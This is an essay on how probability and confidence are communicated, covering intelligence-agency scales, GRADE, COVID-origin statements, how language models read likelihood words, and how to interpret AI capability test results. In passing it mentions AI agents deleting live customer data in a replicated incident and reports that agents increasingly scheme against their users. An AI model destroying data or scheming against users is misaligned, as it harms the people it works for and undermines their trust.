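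Participants had the correct range printed next to the question, so the figure for brackets measures only how many of them noticed the range and accepted it. Even so, nearly a fifth of best estimates fell outside it. The experiment didn't ask participants to make any decisions.

The overlap formula also gives low scores to correct answers that are narrower than the official range. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10 to 15 per cent has not misunderstood the term, but scores only 33 per cent. In 2021 Mandel and Irwin rescored the same data by the share of each participant's range that lay inside the official one. On this measure the narrow answer scores 100 per cent, and the answer of 1 to 15 scores 71. Agreement rose in every format, but brackets kept their advantage, so the finding holds under both formulas.

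A later experiment tested whether readers need the word if they have the numerical range. About 1,200 Canadians and Americans read a forecast that used NATO's five-step scale, where "unlikely" means 10 to 40 per cent and "likely" means 60 to 90. They saw the word, the range, or both. Agreement was as good with the range alone as with both, and much worse with the word alone. Readers who saw only the word gave median answers close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had seen NATO's scale moments earlier.

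About one in nine readers who saw the words without percentages answered 50 per cent and gave no range, compared with about one in 300 in the other groups. They may not have been thinking of a probability. The forecast may also have contributed, because it said that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die, and "half" was the only proportion these readers saw. Without the people who answered about 50, the medians fell inside NATO's ranges.

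If readers don't adopt the official meanings of probability phrases, an organisation could define the phrases as readers already understand them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the numbers that American participants gave for the IPCC's phrases, then tested them on answers from Australian and British participants. The IPCC's own ranges contained about a quarter of the Australian and British participants' best estimates, and the new ranges contained 41 to 50 per cent.

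The new scales have drawbacks. "Very likely" starts at 65 or 75 per cent, depending on the method, and "likely" at 45 or 40, so a writer could correctly call something "likely" when it would probably not happen. The wider range for "very likely" would also contain more readers' answers regardless of how they understood the term, and writers could not use the scale to distinguish an 80 per cent chance from a 99 per cent one. Asking readers what they understand is a poor way to design a whole scale, though it is a good way to test one.

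### The case for numbers

People who want writers to give numbers argue that a likelihood should pass on the writer's judgement unchanged. Kent's board failed at this, and the later experiments suggest that publishing a scale only partly solves the problem. Putting numbers next to the words, or in place of them, works considerably better. The evidence for this is strong, since the result holds for three official scales and two ways of measuring agreement.

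Advocates of numbers also argue that good forecasters can distinguish more levels of probability than a short list of words can express. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels, while Directive 203 has seven. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events to a few levels, including levels like those in the official scales, and found that the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

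The loss can be calculated for a single forecast. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasters, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states r, the average penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The first part, p(1 − p), is unavoidable, and the second comes from rounding. Suppose the true chance is 78 per cent and a reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5 per cent, the middle of the American range. The unavoidable penalty is 0.172, and rounding adds only 0.011.

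For rare disasters, this score gives little weight to differences in probability that can change a decision. "Almost no chance" covers both 1 and 5 per cent, and treating either as 3 per cent adds only 0.0004 to the penalty. But suppose a company reads that there is "almost no chance" of its AI agent destroying customers' data, which would be a £50 million loss that a £1 million safeguard would prevent. The safeguard is worth buying at 5 per cent, where the expected loss is £2.5 million, but not at 1 per cent, where it is £500,000. The company cannot tell from the phrase whether to buy it.

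Numbers also let other people check the forecaster. If an analyst labels a hundred events "likely", the analyst has kept to Directive 203 whether 56 or 79 of them happen. Someone who wrote 75 per cent each time would be well calibrated if 79 happened and clearly overconfident if 56 did. Even a numerical forecast can't be checked unless it specifies a definite event and a date.

### False precision and the preference for words

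The usual objection to numerical probabilities is that a figure such as 70 per cent looks calculated when it may be one analyst's impression. Kent gave up his eleven-step table partly for this reason. The worry has long slowed reform. According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, and nearly four decades later American officials were still looking for a better way to express uncertainty.

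A writer can reduce false precision by giving a range or a round number. "Between 60 and 80 per cent" shows how rough the estimate is, while "likely" leaves the reader to guess both the estimate and its roughness. In "likely (55–80%)", however, the range defines the word and doesn't describe the analyst's uncertainty about the event. The analyst may have meant 75 to 80, and a reader can easily mistake the definition for a margin of error. Writers can avoid this confusion by giving their own range without the official word.

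Sometimes nobody has a basis for even a rough range. Kent advised writing only "possible" in such cases, but readers put a number on the word anyway. In Wark's survey the most common answer for "possibly" was 50 per cent, and only about half the respondents were within ten points of it. It would be clearer to write that the odds can't be estimated and explain why. Kent noted that officials seldom accept this answer, and may threaten to take their question to someone less expert who will answer it.

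Writers also prefer words because they find them more natural to produce, but people generally prefer to receive numbers. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) makes this point and adds that vague wording helps forecasters keep their credibility after a mistake. Readers therefore have reason to distrust a writer's preference for words, especially when the writer is a company describing its own product. The habit can change. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers out of ten beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because the numbers might look scientific, but they grew used to them. The head of the trial reported that people paid closer attention to the judgements.

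### The advice readers hear in a word

A harder objection is that words convey something that numbers leave out. "There is some chance that she will come" and "it is doubtful that she will come" may describe the same low probability, but the first encourages a host to lay a place at the table and the second discourages it. Kent had noticed this himself. A 30 per cent chance of something important deserves serious attention, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound negligible.

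Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how the choice between words and numbers affects trust in the forecaster. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or put the chance at about 20 or 70 per cent. Participants were then told that they had acted on the forecast, learned what had happened to the shares, and rated the adviser.

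After a low forecast, the adviser who had said "20 per cent" kept more credibility if the shares rose, and the one who had said "unlikely" gained more if they fell. When the forecast was high, the choice between words and numbers made no difference. A second experiment with 601 people, using 25 and 75 per cent as the numbers, gave the same pattern. Participants found that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while "about a 25 per cent chance" conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation. On average they thought "unlikely" meant 48 per cent, which fits the idea that they heard it as "don't buy" and gave little thought to the odds.

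Anyone who writes about AI risk has the same choice. "It is unlikely that the model could help someone to attack a power station" sounds reassuring, while "there is a 20 per cent chance that it could" sounds alarming. A developer that wants to release the model has a reason to choose the first. Collins and Mandel recommend separating the forecast from the advice, giving the forecast as a number and the advice as a reasoned argument. This answers the objection fairly well, because the reader still gets the advice and can now see who is giving it.

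Words can change decisions even when readers understand them correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes gave 200 British participants lottery tickets that paid 200 pence if they won, and asked for the lowest price they would accept. Some learned that a win was "likely" and others that it had a 75 per cent chance, which makes the ticket worth 150 pence on average. In groups matched by age and sex, participants who saw "likely" and read it as roughly 75 per cent set prices about 23 pence lower than those who saw the number.

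This is probably because someone who guesses that "likely" means 75 per cent can't be sure of the guess, and people tend to pay less for a gamble with unknown odds. Only 51 people saw numbers, and the difference was clear at just two of the five levels tested, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect would not necessarily make readers of a safety report more cautious, since they may undervalue a good safeguard if the report says it is "likely" to work.

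### How language models read the same words

Language models now sort and summarise incident reports, for example at MIT and the OECD, so they too have to interpret words like "likely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what percentage each of eleven expressions stood for and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

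The models put the words in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 for people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96, so the models treat the two words more like exact opposites. If a model writes "side effects are unlikely", a human reader will probably take the risk to be slightly lower than the model would.

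Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to express it, and later asked the same model what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four models, all small, did worse. A database that uses a small model to turn probabilities into words could therefore lose nearly all the information in them. With a large model the loss is modest, but keeping the original number in the summary avoids it.

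A model can know what a likelihood phrase means and still use it inaccurately. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer questions while expressing their uncertainty in words, then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, this was 68 per cent for "almost certain" and 36 per cent for "very likely". People understand the phrases to mean 92 and 85 per cent.

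These values were fitted for one older model, and some phrases were rare. GPT-4o's value for "likely" was zero, which probably reflects the fitting more than the model. Even with the fitted values, the phrases only moderately separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the warning applies to any system. If a chatbot writes that a company's account of an incident is "very likely" true, its ability to define the phrase correctly isn't evidence that such statements usually turn out to be true, which only a record of its past judgements could show.

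### A British forecast about AI and cyber attacks

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast that uses the British yardstick. The Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of a computer intrusion more effective and efficient. It also judged that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or did not change.

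A reader who knows the yardstick learns that the first judgement has a probability of at least 95 per cent and the second 40 to 50 per cent. A reader who does not know it will probably understand the first well enough, since Wark's analysts agreed more on "almost certainly" than on any other expression. The second is worded much like Kent's "serious possibility", and few people would guess that it means only slightly less than even odds. The head of a hospital's computer department who took it to mean 10 per cent might put off an expensive upgrade.

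Printing "40 to 50 per cent" after the phrase would easily correct that, but the forecast still could not be checked. "More vulnerable" has no agreed measure, so two experts could look at the same systems in 2027 and disagree about whether they had become more vulnerable. They could also disagree about whether the condition about defences had been met, since some organisations will have improved theirs and others will not.

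A scorable forecast would name a specific event, such as an attack before the end of 2027 in which AI tools help to shut down a British hospital's or power company's systems for more than a day. The analysts would have to make a new estimate of that event's probability, which might be far from 40 per cent. They could also keep the broader judgement, with its range stated in the sentence, for readers who need the general picture.

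## Confidence, and how it differs from likelihood

Replacing "likely" with "60 per cent" makes an estimate of probability more precise, but it doesn't show whether the estimate comes from a long record or a quick guess. Confidence is how well supported the estimate is, and it determines how far the estimate should move when new evidence arrives.

### Two estimates of 60 per cent

Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent asks permission before deleting a file. One engineer has watched ten deletions, and the agent asked before six of them. Another has logs of 1,000 deletions, and the agent asked before 600. Both put the chance that it will ask next time at 60 per cent. The agent then deletes five more files without asking. The first engineer's estimate falls to 40 per cent (6 out of 15), while the second's falls only to 59.7 per cent (600 out of 1,005).

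In general, an estimate p that rests on n observations should change to

(np + s) ÷ (n + m)

after m new observations, where s is the number in which the event happened. The number n measures confidence in its simplest form, since the larger it is, the less any new observation moves the estimate.

The formula assumes that the new observations are of the same kind as the old. If the developer had replaced the underlying model overnight, the 1,000 logged deletions would be much weaker evidence, and an engineer who still answered 59.7 per cent would be overconfident.

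Most judgements in AI reports do not come from counts. An analyst can still estimate how many direct observations the evidence for a judgement is equivalent to, but nobody can calculate that number for a claim about a single past event or a company's motives. Organisations therefore use words to grade how well the evidence supports a judgement.

### Three ways of grading support

American intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. As the agencies' estimates define these levels, high confidence means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

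Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that it is hard to combine the factors behind confidence on a single scale. Official guidelines tell analysts to consider the quality and quantity of information, gaps in knowledge, possible deception and the strength of their inferences, but don't explain how to combine them. Some of these factors may not matter in a given case. For example, one decisive source can justify a firm judgement, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

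The IPCC asks its authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, before they choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". Rating both is useful because evidence and agreement can differ. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of climate scientists who run detailed, rigorous simulations but get substantially different results because they use different models or data.

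Medicine's best-known system for rating evidence is GRADE, which an international group of health researchers began developing in 2000. It grades the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens to people, usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower or raise the grade for specific reasons.

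| Reason | Direction | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws in the studies, such as patients who knew which treatment they were getting |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results that differ between studies without explanation |
| Indirectness | Down | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in question |
| Imprecision | Down | Too few patients or events to pin down the effect |
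| Publication bias | Down | Signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished |
| Large effect | Up | A difference too big for the likely biases to explain |
| Dose–response | Up | More exposure goes with more effect |
| Opposing bias | Up | Any remaining bias would have hidden the effect |

Under these rules, a claim can be rated as strongly supported even if nobody could test it in a trial. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in humans is observational, because researchers could not assign people to smoke for thirty years. But smokers get the disease many times more often than non-smokers, and heavy smokers more often than light ones, so reviewers can raise the grade. Anyone who disagrees with a GRADE rating can see which reason to dispute, which isn't possible when an intelligence agency states only "moderate confidence."

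GRADE's early definitions of its levels were based on how likely further research was to change confidence in an estimate. For a high-grade estimate, this was "very unlikely". The group later redefined the levels by how close the true effect probably lies to the estimate. The two definitions differ when nobody will do further research, because a poorly supported estimate may then never change even though it could easily be wrong.

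### Why one mark is not enough

A 50 per cent estimate can come from a rigorous study showing that an election is evenly balanced, or from someone who has not looked at the election. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which.

A confidence level without a likelihood is just as incomplete. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* quotes a US judgment, made "with high confidence" but with no probability, that Iran could not produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The 2002 US estimate on Iraq had the same fault. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that its "high confidence" in Iraq's weapons programmes could have meant that the programmes were 90 per cent likely to exist, or that most analysts agreed on a likelihood of something like 60 per cent. The two readings might have led to different debates about the invasion.

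### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses published accounts to reconstruct the advice he received. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 per cent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60. Most people seemed to put it at about 80, and some went as low as 40 or even 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and called the odds fifty-fifty.

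Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the spread of estimates mixed up likelihood and confidence, and that a decision maker who must act now needs only one figure for likelihood. If one urn of 100 marbles holds 40 red ones and another holds 80, somebody who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of getting a red one. In the same way, an adviser who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally plausible should report 60, or 67 if the higher estimate is twice as plausible. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69, well above Obama's fifty-fifty. The lowest estimate deserved less weight because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence.

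Averaging analysts' estimates works only if everybody has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by giving a war a 5 per cent chance. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. If they pooled what they knew, both would go higher, to about 84 per cent by Bayes' rule if the two discoveries are independent evidence. A summary that gave "30 to 40 per cent" would badly understate the danger.

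Obama may not have been estimating odds when he said "fifty-fifty." *The Point Of Probabilities*, on John Kay's website, disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading of the remark and presents it as Obama acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If so, a better average would not have helped him much.

Obama also had to decide whether to wait for more intelligence, and the 69 per cent was not enough for that decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report *responsiveness*, how far an estimate might move within a stated period. They wrote three versions of what analysts could have told the president, all starting from 70 per cent.

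| Prospects for new evidence | Where the estimate might be after a month | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have exhausted their sources | 60, 70 or 80 per cent, equally likely | Small |
| Some further evidence will arrive | 80 (a 75 per cent chance), 50 (20 per cent) or 0 (5 per cent) | Moderate |
| Collection may settle the matter | 100 (a 35 per cent chance), 70 (50 per cent) or 0 (15 per cent) | Large |

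The possible estimates in each row must average 70 per cent, because an analyst who expects to be at 80 next month should already be at 80. A president who read only "70 per cent, moderate confidence" could not have told which row applied, and so could not have known whether waiting offered an even chance of certainty, as in the last row, or little, as in the first. Waiting was also risky, because the people in the compound might have noticed the surveillance.

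### Can a near-certain judgement have low confidence?

Directive 203 lets analysts choose a likelihood and a confidence level separately, which looks odd when the likelihood is near 0 or 100 per cent. If an analyst thinks a claim is 99 per cent likely, new evidence can raise the estimate by only one point and is unlikely to lower it much, since otherwise the analyst would have given a lower figure. On this view, "99 per cent, low confidence" is close to a contradiction.

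The objection is right that large changes must be rare, as the averaging rule from the bin Laden example shows. An analyst at 95 per cent can expect at most a 5 per cent chance of discovering that the claim is false, and at most a 10 per cent chance of dropping to 50 per cent or below. But the amount of evidence behind the estimate determines how far it falls if contrary evidence arrives. A 95 per cent estimate based on evidence worth a single observation falls to 47.5 per cent after one contrary case, while one based on evidence worth 1,000 observations falls to 94.9 per cent. Low confidence can therefore warn the reader that a change, if it comes, will be large.

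In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a nuclear reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar. By his account, Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But the agency had found no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a weapon, so he gave that judgement only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive strikes required an imminent threat, and decided not to attack. The reactor was also years from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting carried little risk. Israel bombed the site later that year.

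The low rating affected the decision even though the probability was close to certain. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this with a criminal trial, where jurors should not convict someone merely because people like the defendant usually turn out to be guilty. Someone who uses force has to justify it to others with evidence about the case itself. But Hayden's explanation was more useful than his label, because a president who heard only "low confidence" might have concluded that the CIA doubted the reactor's purpose.

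### How readers understand confidence levels

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, in which experts and non-experts alike conflated probability with confidence. A confidence level should change how wide a range readers put around an estimate, but it had more effect on the estimate itself. A reader who sees "likely, low confidence" may therefore lower the probability from, say, 70 to 55 per cent, when it would be better to keep 70 and widen the range.

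Adding numbers does not seem to help readers understand confidence levels. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave participants descriptions of three military operations that included both probability phrases and confidence levels. Numerical ranges helped them understand the probability phrases, as in the experiments on word scales, but not the confidence levels, even when the width of the range varied with the confidence level. In a later experiment with 510 people, Duke explained why the analyst was uncertain, and participants' approval of the operations then matched the stated confidence more closely.

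Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2017 experiments support the same conclusion. They described three proposals (a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel) to 223 officers and officials at the US National War College. Each description gave a probability, then said in plain words how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how far they disagreed, and whether further investigation might change their estimate. The researchers varied each of these at random, and each affected at least some of the participants' answers.

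The officials also combined the information sensibly. When the analysts said their estimate could change substantially, support for gathering more information averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and disagreement among the analysts made no significant difference. When the estimate was unlikely to change, support averaged 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they did not. The cases were hypothetical, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real decisions. But people who confuse "likely" with "low confidence" can evidently use the same information when a writer spells it out.

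Untrained people can also judge separate aspects of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 members of the public to make political forecasts and rate their evidence, the room for reasonable disagreement and the chance that further study would change their minds. Participants gave the same rating on all three for only 17 per cent of the forecasts. When asked about Hillary Clinton's chances in 2016, for example, they tended to report plenty of reliable evidence and little prospect of changing their minds, but also much room for disagreement.

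Writers may fear that admitting weak support will make readers trust them less. The evidence on giving a range, a related way of admitting uncertainty, is mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in studies of environmental risk, between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

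### The origin of COVID-19

American intelligence agencies' statements on the origin of the COVID-19 virus show how the public receives a confidence level. The agencies have always called two explanations plausible: natural exposure to an infected animal and an incident connected with a laboratory in Wuhan.

| Statement | Natural origin | Laboratory | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
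| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | Department of Energy and FBI | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 (CIA only) | | CIA, low confidence | |

ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the source of the 2021 row, attributes the agencies' disagreement largely to differences in how they weighed the intelligence, the scientific publications and the gaps in both. The four agencies that favoured a natural origin are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence, and a reader cannot weigh them against the one agency with moderate confidence just by counting agencies.

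The summary also reports that most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". This puts a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids. The fuller *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) more helpfully explains that confidence was low because some engineering techniques leave no trace and scientists know too little about which features arise naturally in coronaviruses.

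ODNI's June 2023 report omits confidence levels. It states that almost all agencies assess that the virus "was not genetically engineered", without "probably" or "low confidence". A reader comparing the two documents could easily conclude that the case had become much stronger. More agencies had reached a view, but readers can't tell from the report whether the support for that view had improved.

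The CIA's change of position in January 2025 attracted more attention. The statement CBS News quoted gave the "low confidence" label first and added that both origins remained plausible. The Daily Mail left out the label in its headline, "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated that headline as misleading. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's new director, also left out the label in the television interview remarks that TribLive quoted, although he said "most likely".

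Other outlets, including CBS News, Fortune (2025) and KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, reported the CIA's low confidence. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* had also reported confidence levels in 2021. But CBS News and Fortune both called the judgement a "finding", in identical sentences that must have had a common source. To many readers, that word suggests that an investigator has discovered something.

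According to those sentences, the change did not come from new intelligence. KSL reported, citing a senior official, that the previous director, William Burns, had asked analysts to make a clear determination. The CIA's "more likely" could describe a move from 50 to 55 per cent or a much larger one.

Fortune explained low confidence as a sign that the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". These conditions differ in how much new evidence should change an estimate. One good document could transform the estimate if evidence is deficient, but should hardly move it if there is already a great deal of evidence on both sides, even though the estimate is near the middle.

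The COVID-19 judgements also show why poor support and responsiveness need separate descriptions. ODNI's analysts named evidence that would change their assessment, such as the specific route by which the virus passed from an animal, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled it before the outbreak. But they thought they would most likely need China's cooperation to get it, and that Beijing was hindering the investigation. The estimate was therefore weakly supported but unlikely to change soon, so an official deciding on laboratory safety rules would have gained little by waiting. A clearer statement might read: *We think a laboratory origin is somewhat more likely than a natural one, at about 55 per cent. We have no direct evidence of either. Records of the laboratory's work in 2019 could settle the question, but we do not expect to obtain them.* The 55 per cent is illustrative, since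 the CIA published no number.

### Grading evidence about AI

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, is a rough counterpart for AI to the IPCC's reviews. Such a review has to combine controlled experiments, incident counts and expert opinion. GRADE's reasons for marking evidence down suit that mixture better than a single "high" or "low" rating.

For example, the claim that a shared database leads agents to destroy live data rests on a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues' replication of the Replit incident. The evidence would start at high under GRADE. A reviewer would mark it down for indirectness, because the application was a demo, and perhaps for inconsistency, because two commercial coding agents deleted nothing. That leaves it at moderate or low for the products companies use.

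Confidence in the claim that agents increasingly scheme against their users in everyday use would start at low, because the evidence is posts that people chose to publish. The steep rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found might count in the claim's favour. But screenshots that nobody could authenticate create a serious risk of bias, so the grade would probably fall to very low. A reader could still think the claim likely, perhaps 75 per cent, while expecting one good study of complete logs to change that figure a great deal.

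Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about drugs. A 1980s aspirin trial is still useful to doctors because the drug and the human body have hardly changed, but developers replace AI models within months. A review of AI research should therefore list the model version and test date beside each grade, and lower the grade when the developer replaces the model, unless somebody has repeated the test on the new one.

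## What a capability test result supports

Much of the evidence that such a review has to grade comes from tests of what models can do. Most readers care about a test score only as evidence that a model can do a job or that it cannot do something dangerous, and these claims need different evidence.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The model scored 70 per cent | A record of the model version, the test, the set-up, the scoring rule and the number of runs |
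| The model can do y | Success at y, or at something at least as hard, without cheating or having seen the answers in training |
| The model cannot do y | Repeated failure at something no harder than y, after a serious effort to help the model succeed |

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but failures don't fully prove that it can't, because someone else may find a better prompt.

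### One model, two scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3 per cent.

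Both scores are correct, but they have different uses. The 100 is better evidence of whether the model can solve these problems, because the adapted set-up drew out more of what it can do. The 70.3 is better for comparing models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, so it was ahead when both models worked under the same conditions. A chart with Astra at 100 and Fable at 79 would reverse that order by comparing a tailored set-up with a general one. The standard set-up scores don't settle which model would do better if each developer adapted the set-up to its own model.

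Astra's score of 70.3 would have been poor evidence that it could not solve the remaining problems. Claims that a model cannot do something also go out of date quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that humans could solve every environment in the test and that leading models scored under 1 per cent, but one of those models scored 100 per cent eight months later.

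### No successes in twenty trials

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 attempts to break into a test server, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is 14 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would fail all 20 less than one time in twenty. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts would still fail all 20 more than a third of the time. An attacker can try repeatedly, and at 14 per cent per attempt, 20 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row.

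The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often aren't. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 20 trials were five attempts at each of four tasks, and the attempts at a task always came out the same way, the evaluator would have only four independent results, and the upper bound would be 53 per cent.

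The 14 per cent bound also accounts only for chance. If the evaluators forgot to give the model a tool it needed, another thousand failures would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent, even though the model might break in easily with the tool. The test may also differ from real use, where an attacker might spend weeks on one target, give the model information about it and take over whenever the model got stuck. More trials of the same test cannot reveal these problems, so a report of "0 out of 20" should say what the evaluators did to help the model succeed and how the test differed from the situation that worries them.

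A test can also be too easy to set an upper bound on a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that it could not set a bound with those tasks. METR still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend from earlier models, weaknesses it had seen in an open-ended research task and a little information from Anthropic. The judgement is therefore a forecast, and omitting "likely" would have overstated the evidence.

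### Level on the index, apart at work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. An index combines many benchmarks into one number, which shows a general trend but hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing code would have chosen the wrong one.

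Benchmarks may also leave out much of what a job involves. Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the average score was 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 points higher for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. No model met the standard on any task. The tasks and the standard come from one employer, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed elsewhere. But the result is good evidence that models with similar index scores can differ substantially in usefulness.

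Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a benchmark score as a measure of capability assumes a theory, usually unstated, of what being capable means. Most reports use average accuracy, which counts every question equally. Exam designers often use *item response theory* instead, which estimates a candidate's ability from how hard the questions were as well as how many answers were right. When Jo and Wilson applied both methods to seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a lower estimated ability on one set because its questions were easier.

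Jo and Wilson accept that developers use benchmarks as rough engineering tools and need simple scores to work fast. The problem comes when somebody outside the company takes the same score as evidence about safety or progress without knowing what the developers had assumed.

### METR's time horizons

METR tries to make scores easier to interpret by expressing them in human working time. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

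METR (2026) explains how it makes the estimate. It has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled people to do the task and takes an average of the successful times. For others a researcher estimates the time. The model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits the curve

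P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on about 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 37 per cent of thirty-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would then be only about 70 minutes, so a headline of "12 hours" describes a model that often fails at much shorter work.

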